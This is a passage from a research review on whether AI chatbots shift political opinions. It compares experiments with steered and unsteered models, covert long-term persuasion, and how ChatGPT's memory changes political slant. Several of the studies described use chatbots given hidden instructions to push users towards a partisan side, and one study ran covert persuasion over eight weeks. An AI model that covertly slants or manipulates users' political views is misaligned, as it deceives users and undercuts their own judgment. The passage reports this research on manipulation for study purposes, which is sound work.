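Some people whose chatbot favoured the other side grew annoyed or argued with it, and others came to agree with it. When the chatbot pressed for funding for public safety and veterans, one Democrat objected that schools were already badly underfunded. The participant then asked for more reasons, brought up the high suicide rate among veterans, which the chatbot had not mentioned, and finally moved 10 percentage points from education to veteran services.

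### Rhetorical techniques and framing

Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4, a more capable model, mark which of 23 persuasion techniques the chatbot used in the budget conversations. All three versions relied mostly on the same techniques, including appeals to values, appeals to authority and repetition. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and a second, longer list of techniques gave a similar result.

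The team then had GPT-4 label the chatbot's framing, meaning which aspects of the budget it stressed. The framing differed significantly across the three versions (p ≤ 0.001). The conservative-biased model's responses focused more on security, with phrases such as "the safety of our citizens", and mentioned what veterans had given up for the country. The liberal-biased model's responses focused more on fairness and the economy, and recommended "investing in education and welfare for a more equitable society". Both models differed significantly from the control model, and the conservative-biased model differed more.

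The researchers conclude that the biased models used different framing "instead of" different techniques. The evidence for a difference in framing is good, but a p-value of 0.07 is weak grounds for ruling out a difference in technique. Errors in GPT-4's labelling could also have hidden a difference in technique. The researchers checked only 5 per cent of its technique labels, from about 15 conversations, and judged 95 or 96 per cent of them accurate. They checked whether the techniques GPT-4 had marked seemed reasonable, but not whether it had missed any, so it could have overlooked half of them and still passed.

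The difference in framing is also close to what the instructions alone would produce, since they named the services each biased model should favour. It is hard to argue for police funding without mentioning safety, or for welfare without mentioning people in need.

For the same reason, the analysis cannot show that framing caused the shifts. The biased models differed from the control in both the position they took and the aspects of an issue they stressed, so either could have caused the shifts. Fisher and colleagues did not report whether budgets changed more in conversations that used a given frame more. They also never compared framing with persuasion, though GeekWire reported that framing "proved more impactful than persuasion". To make that comparison, they would need chatbots that recommend the same budget for different reasons, such as one that defends school funding as fair and another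 that defends it as a way to prevent crime.

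## Whether the effect extends to ordinary chatbots and lasts

Fisher and colleagues tested one older model with one set of strongly partisan instructions, and only on American partisans recruited online. The policies were obscure, the budget was imaginary, the conversations were short and compulsory, and participants gave their final answers immediately afterwards. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call for studies in other countries and over longer periods.

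No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with the same tasks and instructions, but larger experiments have since changed some of its features. For example, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured political behaviour rather than decisions about an imaginary budget, and reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on that behaviour as well as on attitudes.

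### Chatbots that nobody has steered

Both biased models in the Washington experiment were steered, meaning they had instructions to favour one side. Most people use something closer to an unsteered model, which is one used as its maker released it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

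The team measured the political positions of 43 models, partly by having them answer the same survey questions as American voters. They then picked the most conservative-leaning and most liberal-leaning models on each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes). On gun control, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

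The 1,523 American participants considered one policy proposal on each topic, which gave 6,072 usable answers. For every topic, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six conditions. In four of them, the person talked with a conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning model, either steered or unsteered. Steered models had a hidden instruction to argue one side, while unsteered ones were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The fifth condition used a chatbot instructed to present both sides, and the sixth had no conversation. After three minutes of conversation, participants chose to support or oppose the proposal.

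| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Average effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | +3.5 |
| Unsteered models | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 |
| Steered compared with unsteered models | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | +10.6 |

In the first two rows, an odds ratio above 1 means people ended up closer to the position of the model they talked to. In the third row, it means steering made the models more persuasive.

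The average of 3.5 points comes from the steered conversations. It would have been higher if the researchers had steered more of the models, so it is a poor guide to the influence of chatbots in general.

The estimated effect of unsteered models is close to zero and fairly precise. Converted to percentage points, the published interval runs from about −1.7 to +1.4, and the smallest effect the team preregistered as meaningful is roughly 4. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an effect of that size, but unsteered models could still move opinion by a point or so.

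Even the "conservative-leaning" models came out on the Democratic side of the scale overall when they answered as voters. If both groups of models had pushed people to the left, comparing one group with the other would have missed it. Aldahoul and colleagues also compared each group with people who had talked to the neutral chatbot or to none, which would have revealed a sizeable shared push. They found no sign of one, with odds ratios of 0.97 and 0.99.

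The steered conversations come closest to replicating the Washington result. Here too the instruction was hidden, and models steered in either direction moved people towards the side they argued for. The instruction was milder than "radical left US Democrat", the models were newer and the issues were ones most voters know. Because the effect appeared despite these differences, it probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of GPT-3.5 or the Lacey Act.

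Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether people who were more familiar with language models were swayed less. They found no such interaction effect for either steered or unsteered models, which is another reason to doubt that general knowledge of AI protects people. Fisher and colleagues did not include this kind of interaction in their analysis of AI knowledge.

### An earlier study that found an effect

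Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had reached a different conclusion about unsteered models. Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, they recruited 935 registered American voters, of whom 695 discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. The models favoured Biden, although the researchers had not asked them to persuade anyone.

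Each voter divided 100 per cent between the two candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Nearly 20 per cent of Trump's initial supporters became less supportive of him, and 24 per cent of initially neutral voters moved to Biden. Support among Biden's initial supporters did not change significantly.

Potter and colleagues measured the widening lead by comparing the same voters before and after they talked to models that all leaned one way. Some of the widening could come from thinking about the election for a few minutes or from answering the same question twice. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned people to models with opposite leanings and compared the groups, which removes changes that any conversation would cause. Potter and colleagues write that they cannot identify which feature of the models caused the shift,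 although neutral voters moved further towards Biden when the model's responses favoured him more.

The tasks also differed, and a discussion of two candidates' records may give a model more opportunity to show slant than three minutes on a single proposal. When Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the harms of each candidate's policies, for example, the models refused to answer 35.6 per cent of the time for Biden and 16.9 per cent for Trump. The models also dated from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. The 2024 result is therefore a reason to test unsteered models on candidates again, but it is weaker evidence about today's chatbots than the 2026 null result.

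That null result doesn't settle the question either. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, every version of the chatbot, including a "non-directive" one, shifted opinions relative to a control group. Also, none of the four topics that Aldahoul and colleagues used was obscure. People who already have a view on gun control may be unmoved by a mild slant that would influence them on a subject they have never heard of.

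In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read short accounts of two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version and others read a summary that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. The participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate.

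*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's readers 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Karell told Dolan that well-known events would probably have produced no effect. The difference is small, and these people read a text instead of holding a conversation. Still, like the Topic Opinion Task, the experiment used subjects on which few people have firm opinions, and it suggests that in such cases a chatbot's slant can matter a little even when no one has instructed it to be biased.

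### How slanted ordinary answers are

The influence of an unsteered model depends partly on how slanted its answers are. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and put them to five newer models. Three AI judges classified the original and new answers. They rated 81 per cent of the original answers as neutral, 13 per cent as liberal and 6 per cent as conservative. The newer models gave fewer neutral answers, between 64 and 80 per cent, and each model leaned liberal on balance. The judges often disagreed, so these percentages are rough. Even so, most of the answers were much less partisan than those of the biased chatbots in the Washington experiment.

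Replaying questions in this way misses the effect of a user's own history with the chatbot. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) therefore ran an audit through people's own accounts, reported in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT the same questions. Each person asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side).

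With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Answers with and without memory also differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from framing, through what the answers emphasised, as it did in the Washington budget conversations.

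These results are preliminary, and they measure how much personalisation changes ChatGPT's answers, not how slanted it is overall or whether anyone changed their mind. They do suggest a difference from the Washington experiment, where the most striking result was that people moved towards the opposite party. ChatGPT's memory seems to tilt answers slightly towards the party a user already supports.

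### Steered chatbots and supporters of the other side

The evidence that steered models can persuade people who disagree with them has become much stronger since 2024. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), reports experiments on support for political candidates. In the American experiment mentioned earlier, Trump and Harris supporters moved two to four points out of 100 towards the other candidate. More than 2,000 participants talked to the chatbot for about six minutes, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The website Brewminate reported that the shifts averaged about ten points in Canada and Poland.

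Participants in those experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), while the Washington participants did not. Warnings about a chatbot's aims tend to reduce its influence, so the candidate experiments may understate how much a chatbot with a hidden aim could influence people. But opinions about a famous politician are probably harder to shift than opinions about covenant marriage.

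For policies, the largest body of evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) describes their three experiments, in which almost 77,000 people talked to one of 19 models about British political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position from a politically balanced set of 707. The published figures imply that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about 10 points out of 100 towards the model's position relative to a control group, which was 41 per cent more than a fixed message written by the same model. The experiments covered far more topics than the Washington one, and in another country, but this average doesn't separate people by party.

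Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) dealt more directly with disagreement in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from 2025. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, the chatbot always argued against the view the participant had just given. The models still outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and the result was much the same whichever side they argued.

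In the first experiment, talking to a chatbot that favoured lower fees for immigrants raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points over a group that had watched an unrelated video, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study with an older model, Claude 3.5, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. Models may have become more persuasive since then, so results from GPT-3.5 could understate the influence of a current model with the same partisan instructions.

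Larger studies therefore support the claim that people move towards a chatbot on the other side, but they don't establish that people move as far as they would towards one on their own side. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, the effect was 6.1 points smaller when the model argued against a participant's party. This was the only one of six such tests to remain significant after a correction for multiple testing (p = 0.037), and only when the researchers combined steered and unsteered conversations. The result also contradicted their registered prediction and their pilot, so they treat it as a finding to replicate.

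### Weeks and years of use

Katharina Reinecke, one of the Washington study's senior authors, pointed out how brief the conversations had been. If a few minutes had such a strong effect, she asked, "what happens when people interact with them for years?" PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* quotes the remark. The researchers could not answer that question from this experiment because they measured opinions once and then told participants about the deception, which would have complicated any later measurement.

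The effects of repeated conversations might add up over years, or each might fade before the next conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. If the Washington budget shifts faded at the same rate, the 8.5 points that Democrats moved to public safety and veterans would shrink to between 3 and 4 after a month. This is only an illustration, because an opinion formed in minutes about an imaginary city could fade much faster.

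The lasting effect may also be doubt more than a new opinion. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that the AI could make them more confident. This conflicts with Fisher and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot that shares a person's political views makes their opinions more extreme, though confidence and extremity are not the same thing.

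All of these figures describe what happens after a conversation that researchers arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for a preregistered field experiment:

- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally.
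- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

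This is the best available evidence on Reinecke's question, and it suggests that multiplying the effect of one required conversation by the number of days in a year would be badly wrong. The effect may have been small because people seldom bring up a given economic policy when they are using a chatbot to write emails or plan dinner. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. Secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason, since the steering in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues was hidden too and added more than 10 points in three minutes.

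The small average might reflect larger effects on a few people. If only one user in ten ever raised the policy and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, an average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did raise it, about as much as the open conversation produced. An election depends on the average over all users, but that average could understate the effect on someone who regularly asks a chatbot about politics.

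CITP cites survey estimates that between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults have used AI for election information. Many voters in the experiment by Potter and colleagues wanted to keep talking about politics with the chatbot afterwards. In the Washington experiment, the researchers chose the subject and everyone had to discuss it, so the results are a better guide to what happens once people ask a biased chatbot about a policy than to how often they do so.

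The field experiment also left out the two situations that the Washington team had tried to imitate. Its participants already had a view on the policy in question, whereas most people in the Topic Opinion Task were hearing about their topic for the first time. A person who asks "What is covenant marriage?" may have no other source to compare the answer with. Unlike the Budget Allocation Task, the field experiment did not test advice on a decision. When people ask for help with a choice, a biased chatbot can influence them in a way that it rarely could in ordinary conversation.

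The covert chatbot also argued about only one policy. A company or government trying to influence its users could apply the same slant to every political subject, and small shifts on many issues might affect which party a person supports. Eight weeks is short compared with the years Reinecke had in mind. The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, so any slant that chatbot already had would have affected both groups. The experiment therefore cannot show whether using an unmodified chatbot for years changes anyone's politics.
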